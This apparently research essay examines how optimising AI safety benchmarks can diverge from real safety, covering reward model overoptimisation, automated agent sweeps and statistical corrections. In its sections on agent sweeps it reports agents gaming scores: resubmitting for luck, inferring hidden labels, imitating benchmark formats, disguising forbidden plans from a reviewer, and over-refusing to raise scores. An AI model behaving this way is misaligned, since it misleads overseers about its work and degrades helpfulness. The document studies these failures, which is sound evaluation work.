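The formula assumes that the K interventions are independent draws. In many automated sweeps, agents see earlier results and build on the best ones, so the same number of experiments can push the score much further.

Suppose agents run ten rounds of 100 interventions instead of one round of 1,000, and each round starts from the previous winner. If the gains add up and the new interventions vary as much as the old ones, the final model has a real gain and a divergence of 17.7 each, compared with 2.29 each for the single round. A single round of independent interventions would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ of them to match this.

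Real searches tend to find fewer improvements as they continue. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did. Even so, K understates the pressure on the metric when a search learns from its scores, because the agents may also change what they propose. If softer wording scored well in one round, they are likely to try more of it in the next, whether it made the model safer or only raised the judge's score.

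Gao and colleagues observed a related difference between two ways of improving a language model's answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scoring model picks the best. In reinforcement learning, the model trains repeatedly on the scoring model's scores, with each step starting from the last. The researchers used KL divergence (unrelated to the divergence B) to measure how far each method moved the model's outputs from their starting point. For best-of-n sampling, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n, reaching about 5.9 for n = 1,000. For reinforcement learning, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

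### Reward models that stop helping

These experiments were part of the first careful measurement of how selection on an imperfect score can lead to worse results. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which they prefer. In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so they could measure the true goal cheaply. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised GPT-3-type models against the proxies.

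The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely fitted

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers, and then decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data delayed or reduced the decline.

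The bell-curve calculation cannot explain the decline, because under its assumptions the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal effects, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial gaming, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. They also noted that a gold reward model leaves out any difference between people's judgements and what people really want.

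*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, such a penalty doesn't solve the problem if the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

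*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data, which the 2022 study had left unclear. In its theoretical model, the largest achievable real gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, optimisation has used up the information in the comparisons and cannot raise the limit further.

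They tested the prediction with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, where 1 is a perfect fit. The returns from more data diminish quickly. If every comparison is relevant to every request, 500 times as much data raises the theoretical limit by less than 40%. For a safety sweep, this suggests that the achievable real gain depends on how much information the metric carries about the property, and that running more experiments cannot make up for missing information.

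Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot predict the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. They consider harm the plausible default under strong optimisation. The mathematical results leave this open, because the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions and on how divergence relates to the goal. The 2022 study is also a partial counterexample to their claim about prediction, because the researchers used a formula to predict gold scores well beyond the data used to choose it. But they needed gold scores for smaller values of n to do this, and a sweep that records only the metric has no such measurements of the property.

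## What automated sweeps on safety benchmarks have found

In August 2026 Anthropic released a study in which AI agents searched for ways to fix ten safety problems in small language models. The researchers also tested winning methods on benchmarks and audits the agents had not optimised, which gives some idea of how often a gain on one safety metric carries over to another. Gains usually carried over when the agents optimised several benchmarks together, but did so much less reliably when they optimised only one.

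### How the August study worked

Chen and colleagues gave each safety problem to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result to a leaderboard. The agents could read and extend each other's code. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

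The researchers told the agents which benchmarks counted towards their score but withheld the test questions. A monitoring model checked the code for each method before training and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The targets were five open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each problem, the researchers picked a model with plenty of room to improve.

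Most problems had three benchmarks, and some had up to five. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated the headroom closed:

headroom closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its headroom. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% scores 43%, below the ordinary average of 50%. A method that closes 80%, 70% and 0% scores zero, so an agent can't score well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

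A capability gate disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Damage counted as clear if the new model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which on these tests requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The reported methods made instruction-following worse for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop for all ten problems suggests real damage that the gate was too imprecise to detect.

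A chart in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), shows the best score for each problem.

| Problem | Methods tried | Best headroom closed | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
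| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | A regulation left out of the search |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | New text-adventure games |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries against documents |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
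| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

The agents also beat 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems for which the humans proposed a method. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is subject to the winner's curse.

### Tests that the agents had not optimised

The last column of the table lists the held-out benchmarks, which the agents never saw or heard about. On all ten, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. If the winners had no effect on these benchmarks and each was equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all ten doing better would be about 1 in 1,000.

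The researchers then used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the target over one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For each problem, the researchers audited whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score. They did not use the audits to choose anything, so the audit results are free of the winner's curse. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

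These are good results, and the earlier bell-curve calculation suggests why optimising several benchmarks together would help. There, the winner of 1,000 interventions had an average real gain of 2.29 and an equally large divergence. If the sweep instead selects on the average of four benchmarks, whose divergences are each as large as before but unrelated to each other, the divergences partly cancel. The winner's average real gain then rises to 2.90 and its divergence falls to 0.72.

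The benefit shrinks if the benchmarks share errors, for instance because similar language models judge all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's paper makes a related point about correlated evidence. Some benchmarks in this study used fixed rules instead of a judge, so a tone that misleads judges cannot explain every gain. But the Petri audits used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as both the auditor and the judge, so anything that misleads this model could affect every audit.

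The held-out benchmarks are metrics too, and the researchers deliberately kept them close to the originals. Each had to use new material but test the same mechanism. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as separate mechanisms, so a method that fixed only the first could still pass. Anthropic also notes that the researchers did not check whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

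Ten is also a small sample. Even if passing a held-out benchmark proved that a method improved safety, ten passes out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% among such winners. The failure rate among all the methods a sweep accepts could be different.

### Optimising one benchmark at a time

The researchers ran some teams on just one benchmark to test whether several were necessary. The first team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document or other data it is processing. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on the benchmark the team had optimised. The changes on two other benchmarks were −11.9% and 2.0%. The paper concludes that the method had learned something specific to one benchmark.

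That conclusion is too strong, because the method transferred almost perfectly to one of the two new datasets. A chart in the version that Chen and colleagues published under the other title shows that the method closed 69.4% on a third unseen test, the held-out benchmark with the tool-using agent. The two tests to which it did not transfer at all both come from the other dataset, which was collected from an online game.

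This also weakens the main study's evidence. Its held-out benchmark for prompt injection was the one with the tool-using agent, and a method that worsened results on another benchmark would have easily passed the held-out one. A good result on one unseen benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

A larger experiment used jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method changed scores on three measures the team had not optimised by an average within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one measure rising and the other two falling.

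The average change can be near zero even when individual measures have changed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in a caption in the web version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that one of the three measures is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, so the average mixes safety with helpfulness. If one safety score rose by 12 points, the other fell by 3, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by 9, the average change would be zero. But only one of each winner's three measures rose, and two of the three were unseen safety scores, so at least one of those safety scores must have fallen.

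### Would the gains survive a correction?

If the jailbreak gains were mostly noise, false discovery control would have been enough to remove them. The paper doesn't report the numbers needed for an exact check, but a rough one is possible.

A Bonferroni correction at 5% over 453 tests requires a p-value below about 0.00011, or a gain of at least about 3.7 standard errors. The study's benchmarks average around 200 questions. At that size, the standard error of the gain is at most 5 points if we treat the runs before and after training as independent, so any gain above 18.5 points passes. Smaller gains can also pass when the scores are close to 0% or 100%, because the standard error is then smaller. The table shows how high the untrained model would have to score for the median agent's best method to fail.

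| Benchmark | Headroom closed | Passes Bonferroni if the untrained model scored below |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | about 83% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | about 27% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | about 88% |

The researchers used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90%, and looked for models with as much room to improve as possible. The gains on HarmBench and StrongREJECT would therefore probably survive even this strict correction, but it is less clear whether the JailbreakBench gain would. If HarmBench and StrongREJECT had only 100 questions each, the limits would be about 71% and 78%. These estimates are cautious in one respect, because a team's winner did at least as well as its median agent's best.

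On at least two of the three benchmarks, the agents probably found gains that were real on the metric they optimised but did not carry over consistently to similar benchmarks.

### Refusing more to score better

The jailbreak teams also had a gate that rejected methods for over-refusal. The rejected methods show how much a model can raise its score by refusing more. On HarmBench, they closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for accepted methods. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the most extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% the gate required. Without the gate, a sweep that ranked methods by score would have favoured methods that over-refused, even with a correction for multiple comparisons.

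The same thing happened in a larger experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. This time the agents optimised the Petri audit itself, which rated the model on ten kinds of harm. Their score was the share of the ten ratings that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the improved ratings.

The best accepted method scored 21.61. The highest-scoring method reached 48.02 and did better than the best accepted method on nine of the ten ratings, but it failed the over-refusal gate because it refused too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between these two also failed that gate, as did 69 of the 73 methods rejected in this run overall.

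The gate was a statistical test. A judge rated over-refusal from 1 (none) to 10, and a method failed only if the confidence interval for its rating lay entirely above 1.024. The rejected method that scored 48.02 was rated 1.871. The winner was rated 1.047, with an interval that started exactly at the 1.024 limit. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed by 0.001. A sweep that keeps the highest score a gate allows will tend to pick methods near the gate's edge, including some that pass by luck. In this case the extra over-refusal was very small, so the gates mostly worked as the researchers intended.

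Other gates rejected models that produced gibberish, which a judge would rate as harmless, or that showed more signs of recognising the audit. The recognition gate relied on what the model wrote during the conversation, so it would miss a model that recognised the audit without mentioning it.

The agents could reduce one kind of harm without making another worse, and 116 of the 340 methods scored on the 32-billion-parameter model improved all ten ratings. But because the agents optimised the audit directly, it no longer provided an independent check on the winning methods.

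The same applies to a test on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the comparison covers only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

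### Does a higher score mean a safer model?

For two problems, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, running 100 audits on each. They considered only methods that had passed the capability gate with an overall score above zero.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
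| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In both cases, the audit score improved a lot from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard, so the benchmarks clearly carried information about the audit. From the middle to the top, the audit score hardly changed. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one, although the uncertainty range runs from about 0.6 points safer to 1.1 points less safe.

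The paper offers three possible explanations. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks by the middle of the leaderboard, so that further benchmark gains no longer affected the audit results. The models may have been nearly as safe as such small models could become in half an hour of training. Or safety may still have been improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per problem. Only the first explanation would mean that the top scores were due more to divergence. The researchers have not run the experiments that could distinguish between the three explanations.

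One method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard produced a small gain on the benchmark but made the model significantly worse in the audit than it had been without training. A false discovery correction might well have removed this method because its benchmark gain was so small.

Another experiment found that methods with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in an audit, and that a method with a higher score can do worse. It added searches in which a judge allowed only unusual ideas. On power seeking, the best unusual method closed 41% of the headroom, the same as the ordinary winner, but was far safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the best unusual method closed 34%, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts, but it did worse in the audit and barely improved on the untrained model.

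The agents' ideas were also much less varied than the number of methods suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour good answers over bad ones. If the usual technique for a problem produces a large divergence between the metric and safety, nearly all the methods in the sweep will share it, and comparing them will not reveal it.

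### Cheating with noise and cheating with format

After each run, a monitoring model scanned the agents' work and reasoning for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged case in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), some of which involved more than one kind. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

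A correction that counts every submission would account for the resubmissions, but not for any lasting gain in score from imitating a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 flagged attempts in this study reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. The researchers excluded all 39, but warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

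### When shortcuts pass the unseen tests

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already shown how far agents could push a score and how they might do it. The paper examines how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, which researchers care about because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

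In the main task, a small model labelled which of two chat answers was better, and the agents had to train a larger model on those imperfect labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the larger model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Anthropic gave nine agents different, deliberately vague starting points, and they reached 0.97 within five days at a cost of about $18,000.

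The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to try many random seeds and keep the luckiest, while others used changes in the score to work out hidden test labels. In separate maths and coding tasks, they found shortcuts that let them score well without solving the intended problem. For example, the most common answer to a maths question was often the correct one. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns from the data, and none of them predicted the shortcuts the agents found.

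Some shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, such as harder coding problems. If the same pattern exists in both datasets, a method that exploits it will pass the test on unseen data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. They tested two of the best ideas from the chat task on maths and code. One worked on both, and the other worked only on maths.

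The researchers also tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved results by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's own judgement, so this is not strong evidence that the method cannot work, but the large gain on small models did not predict the result on the production model.

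### Three smaller sweeps

Arcadia Impact, an AI alignment research organisation, looked more closely at how agents behave during a sweep. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions, each scored on a hidden test. During a run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation, asked the agent in the copy what it was trying to achieve, and had another model judge how closely its goal matched the researchers' intent. Agents could lie, but their answers were often frank.

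In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising the hidden one directly. Neither did much damage to the run as a whole, but no one could have detected either from the rising scores.

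In the second run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The metric was too easy, so they reached its maximum almost immediately. They then built harder tests and used them to find a method that worked, which made this the most successful of the three runs. A repeat run went much the same way. Perhaps the agents did better research because they could no longer raise the score, but two runs of one task are weak evidence for this.

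In the third run, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model scored the post. The post barely changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had noticed that the scores varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score by chance. Asking them to concentrate on good research did not stop them, perhaps because they still had their original instructions to maximise the score. Requiring them to argue for one side may also have encouraged bad behaviour.

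In a repeat with a different Claude model, agents made the same resubmissions, but the check-ins also showed some real work. One agent that restarted with no memory of the contest began collecting data from a research forum. It then lost first place on the leaderboard and went back to trying to raise its score.

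## Methods that can reach the divergence

Researchers cannot tell from benchmark scores alone whether a higher score reflects a real gain in safety. They also need trusted measurements of safety or an assumption about how wrong the metric can be. Trusted measurements require a lot of resources, and searching for high scores tends to make such assumptions false.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to measure the property itself on some of the discoveries. In the running example, a sweep of 1,000 interventions led to 270 discoveries. Suppose a team picks 60 of these at random and has experts read each model's answers to realistic requests. If 38 of the 60 show no real gain, the team estimates the target false share as 38/60, or 63%. The standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37/60), or about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is 63% plus or minus 12 points.

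The team draws the sample after the search has ended, so the estimate doesn't depend on how the agents searched or which flaws they exploited. But the estimate doesn't show which of the 210 unaudited discoveries work. About 133 are probably hollow, and the team would have to audit all 210 to identify them.

Labeling takes most of the effort in an audit. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 30% of requests. With 400 expert labels for each version of the model, the standard error of the measured improvement is about 3 percentage points. The audit would usually detect an improvement of 10 points but miss one of 3 points, and every missed improvement makes the target false share look higher. Even at this modest precision, auditing 60 interventions takes more than 24,000 labels.

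The sample also has to be random. Auditing the 60 highest scorers would show the false share among those 60, not among all 270. Auditing hard cases is useful for finding failures but cannot show how common they are. When Crayton checked the automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims, the scorer's F1 score was 0.669 on 550 replies chosen to include many hard ones, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. For the neutral prompt, the reference rater agreed with 67% of the scorer's flags in the hard sample and 96% in the balanced one.

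If the agents see the audit results and keep searching, the audit becomes another metric, and they may find interventions that mislead the experts. Each new round of search therefore needs a new audit.

### Correcting the judge with a few trusted labels

Experts can label only a small fraction of the answers that a judge can. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines expert labels with the judge's.

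1. The judge labels a large set of answers, and the researchers calculate the share it flags as harmful.
2. Experts label a small random sample of similar answers, which the judge labels too. The average difference between the judge's labels and the experts' is an estimate of the judge's error.
3. The researchers subtract this error from the judge's figure.

In the earlier example, a milder tone reduced the flagged answers from 27 to 18 in 100, while the harmful answers stayed at 30 in 100. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers from each version of the model and experts label another 400 from each. On average, the experts will find that the judge's figure is 3 points too low before the change in tone and 12 points too low after it. Both corrected rates are then 30%, so the apparent 9-point gain disappears. The 95% interval for the corrected gain is 0 ± 4 points, compared with ± 6 points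 using the expert labels alone.

With large enough samples, the interval contains the true value at its stated rate, however bad the judge is. A worse judge only makes the interval wider. The method can also produce p-values for the target null. Because these p-values test the hypothesis a safety team cares about, applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to them limits the target false share itself, subject to the usual conditions on dependence.

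The guarantee requires the expert-labelled answers to come from the same distribution as the other answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses a second condition, that the predictions be independent of the data used for inference. A team that tuned its judge on the 400 expert labels could not also use them to estimate the judge's error.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many expert labels a judge can save when labels are yes-or-no and sampling is random. They showed that no unbiased method can save more than a fraction ρ² of the expert labels, even with unlimited judge labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. They also proved that if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model behaves well, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge saves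 at most half the expert labels.

This condition is easy to meet in safety work, because a fairly safe model misbehaves less often than a typical judge makes mistakes. For a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, the formula gives these limits.

| Share of answers that are violations | Expert labels saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 41% |
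| 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 13% |

The theorem applies to the last three rows. As the model becomes safer, the same judge saves fewer labels, because false alarms make up more of what it flags. A much better judge can avoid the limit. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of acceptable answers, it could save up to 85% of the labels at a violation rate of 2%.

Dorner and colleagues also used real data from a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark to calculate the largest share of ground-truth labels that a model judge could save. With yes-or-no labels, the savings stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Better sampling may help a little, and judges can save more labels on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

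The larger difficulty for a sweep is that each intervention needs its own expert labels, because an intervention can change the judge's error. Correcting all 270 discoveries with 400 labels each would take 108,000 labels. A team could correct only a shortlist, but it would need to label fresh answers after drawing up the list, because using the same labels to choose the winner and report its result would reintroduce the winner's curse.

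### Learning from interventions that someone has already audited

Conformal selection compares new candidates with earlier cases whose true outcomes are known, which is meant to avoid the need to audit every candidate. Jin and Candès (2022) developed it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for problems such as drug discovery, where a model predicts which molecules will work and laboratory tests are expensive.

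Suppose a team has audited 199 interventions and knows which ones improved safety. A new intervention gains 8 points on the benchmark, and three of the audited interventions gained at least as much without improving safety. In one version of the method, the new intervention's p-value is (1 + 3)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. The team calculates a p-value this way for every new intervention and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results.

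If the new candidates resemble the audited ones, a candidate has at most a 2% chance of both being useless and having a p-value this low. The p-values all depend on the same 199 cases, but Jin and Candès proved that the procedure still keeps the expected share of false selections at or below q. Whether a selection is false depends on the true outcome here, so the procedure controls the target false share.

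They illustrate the need for such a method with a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, only 3% of which were active. Selecting every molecule that a standard method predicted to be active with 90% confidence gave an error rate of about 80%. Even at 99% confidence, the error rate was above 35%. The stated confidence was correct on average over all the molecules, but not for the few that looked promising. Their procedure kept the error rate almost exactly at the chosen level.

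Conformal selection can use only the information in the score. In the running example, if the 150 hollow gains are as large as the 100 real ones, no cut-off gives a list with few hollow gains, and the procedure will usually select nothing. The procedure becomes useful if the team can find a score that rises more for real gains than for hollow ones.

The guarantee fails if the new candidates differ from the audited ones, and Choi (2026) calculated how badly in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*. Suppose 20% of the audited cases were useless but 80% of the new candidates are. This might happen if a team calibrated on published methods that mostly worked and then screened agents' proposals that mostly don't. In the worst case, the false discovery rate then approaches 40% instead of the nominal 10%. Comparing candidates only with the useless audited cases removes this problem, but it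 requires many such cases. With 199 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, so a procedure screening 1,000 candidates at 10% must select at least 50 or none at all.

A worse failure occurs if the new useless candidates tend to score higher than the old ones. In Choi's worst cases, a very small share of unusual candidates is enough to drive the false discovery rate towards 100%, and the share needed shrinks as the number of useless calibration cases grows.

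Optimisation produces this kind of change. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues studied it in protein engineering in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). Researchers in that field train a model on measured proteins, then use it to design new ones with higher predicted fitness. The designs differ from the measured proteins because the model helped choose them. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) notes that the shift should worsen with more optimisation.

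Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving more weight to measured proteins that the design process would have been likely to propose. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) develops weights for selection with false discovery control. Weighting assumes that the relationship between a candidate's features and its outcome stays the same. This is reasonable for proteins, since a given sequence has the same fitness regardless of how it was proposed.

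In a sweep, whether reweighting works depends on which features it uses. If the only feature is the benchmark score, its relationship to safety can change. A 9-point gain may have reflected real progress among earlier interventions but reflect none once the agents discover that a milder tone misleads the judge. A full description of the intervention keeps the relationship stable, but the agents may propose interventions unlike any that were audited, which leaves no similar cases to reweight.

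Choi proposes auditing a random sample of the new candidates and calibrating on those. This restores the guarantee even if the old data are misleading, but it requires new labels. With a pilot sample of 100 audited interventions and a 10% false discovery limit, a procedure screening 1,000 others must select at least 100 or none. Adding the old cases to the pilot can help if the scores of useless candidates have the same distribution in the old and new data. Without that assumption, Choi's corrected method for combining the two never selects a candidate that the pilot alone would have rejected.

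### Testing against a margin

A team that cannot audit many interventions might still be able to limit how misleading the metric can be. Suppose it knows that the divergence B is at most b points for every candidate. It can then test whether each intervention's expected metric gain exceeds b instead of zero, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to those p-values. The proof that this controls the target false share takes one line:

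if T ≤ 0 and B ≤ b, then T + B ≤ b.

Every intervention that does not improve safety therefore has a true null hypothesis in the new test, so every false discovery about safety is also a false discovery about the margin. The procedure limits the share of false discoveries about the margin to q.

Testing against a margin reduces power. A gain of 6 points with a standard error of 1 is six standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about one in a billion. It is only one standard error above a margin of 5 points, with a p-value of 0.16. More data would help here because 6 is greater than 5, but it would not help an intervention with an expected gain of 4 points, even if that gain were entirely real.

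Justifying b is difficult. It could be based on the judge's agreement with experts, but this gives a weak limit. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that is right on 95% of a model's answers can still be off by 5 points in either direction. Its error can change by up to 10 points between the original model and the modified one, so b would have to be 10. For a margin of 2 points, the judge would have to be right on 99% of the answers from every model in the sweep.

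Limits on specific kinds of error can give a smaller margin. Suppose the judge never flags harmless answers and catches between 85% and 95% of harmful ones, whatever the intervention. If the original model gives harmful answers to 30% of requests, an intervention that does not reduce harmful answers can appear to reduce them by at most 0.95 × 30 − 0.85 × 30, or 3 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach by including the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate of how a model performs.

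Such limits cover only the judge's errors, not unrepresentative requests or changes in whether the model recognises the test. They also have to hold for interventions that nobody has thought of yet. In the earlier example, one intervention in 500 made the judge pass nearly everything. That intervention has the largest gain in the sweep, so it would clear any reasonable margin. A margin can protect against many small errors and still let the worst one through, so a team that relies on a margin first needs to try hard to break its own judge.

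### Interventions known to do nothing

Researchers who look for drug side effects in health records measure systematic error with negative controls, such as drugs that cannot plausibly cause the side effect. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of a group of antibiotics, used 38 negative controls, including vitamin C and a cream for scabies. If the study method were unbiased, the estimated effects of these controls would differ from zero only by chance.

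Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used negative controls to recalibrate p-values. They found that most observational studies would report a significant effect where none existed, and that calibration reduced these false positives to the intended 5%. When they applied calibration to the published literature, at least 54% of the findings with p-values below 0.05 were no longer significant.

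The later paper on vaccine safety by Schuemie and colleagues gives the formula. If bias among the controls has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then a new estimate with standard error s has a null distribution centred on μ instead of zero, with standard deviation √(σ² + s²).

A safety team could do the same with interventions that should not affect safety, such as a little extra training on recipes. Suppose 40 of these controls raise the benchmark score by 2 points on average, and their biases have a standard deviation of 1.5. A new intervention that gains 6 points with a standard error of 1 then has a z-score of (6 − 2)/√(1.5² + 1²), or 2.2, instead of 6. With unlimited data the z-score would rise only to 2.7, because more data reduces the standard error but not the spread of the biases. The calibrated p-value therefore accounts for the benchmark's bias as well as sampling error, provided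 the new intervention's bias is like the controls' biases.

A search undermines this condition because it picks the highest scorers, which tend to have unusually large biases, while the controls are ordinary changes that nobody chose for their scores. The controls are also likely to miss rare failures. If one intervention in 500 breaks the judge, 40 controls have only about an 8% chance of including such an intervention.

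The statistician Bradley Efron's empirical null method needs no designated controls. It estimates the centre and spread of the null distribution from the bulk of the test results, assuming that most tested effects are null. If an unlucky baseline run made every intervention look better, most of the 1,000 z-scores would cluster around, say, 1.5, and the empirical null would be centred there too. The method would also help in the scenario based on Meehl's argument, where 900 useless interventions shift the score slightly up or down. The null distribution would widen to match their spread, and only larger gains would stand out. But in the running example, 750 interventions cluster around zero, and the 150 hollow gains stand out from them just as the real ones do.

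Some controls can detect bias in a particular intervention. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a study of flu vaccination that also measured hospital admissions for injuries, which the vaccine should not affect. A difference in injury admissions between vaccinated and unvaccinated people would suggest that the two groups already differed before vaccination. Similarly, a safety team could collect answers that are certainly harmless from the model before and after each intervention. If the judge flags fewer of them afterwards, the intervention has reduced false alarms without making the model safer. This check takes little enough work to run on a whole sweep, but it cannot detect a change in how many harmful answers the judge misses.

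### A heart drug that improved the wrong measurement

Medical researchers have also tried to establish when a surrogate endpoint can stand in for the outcome that matters. One surrogate that failed was the suppression of extra heartbeats, which are common after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in 1987, tested whether suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden death.

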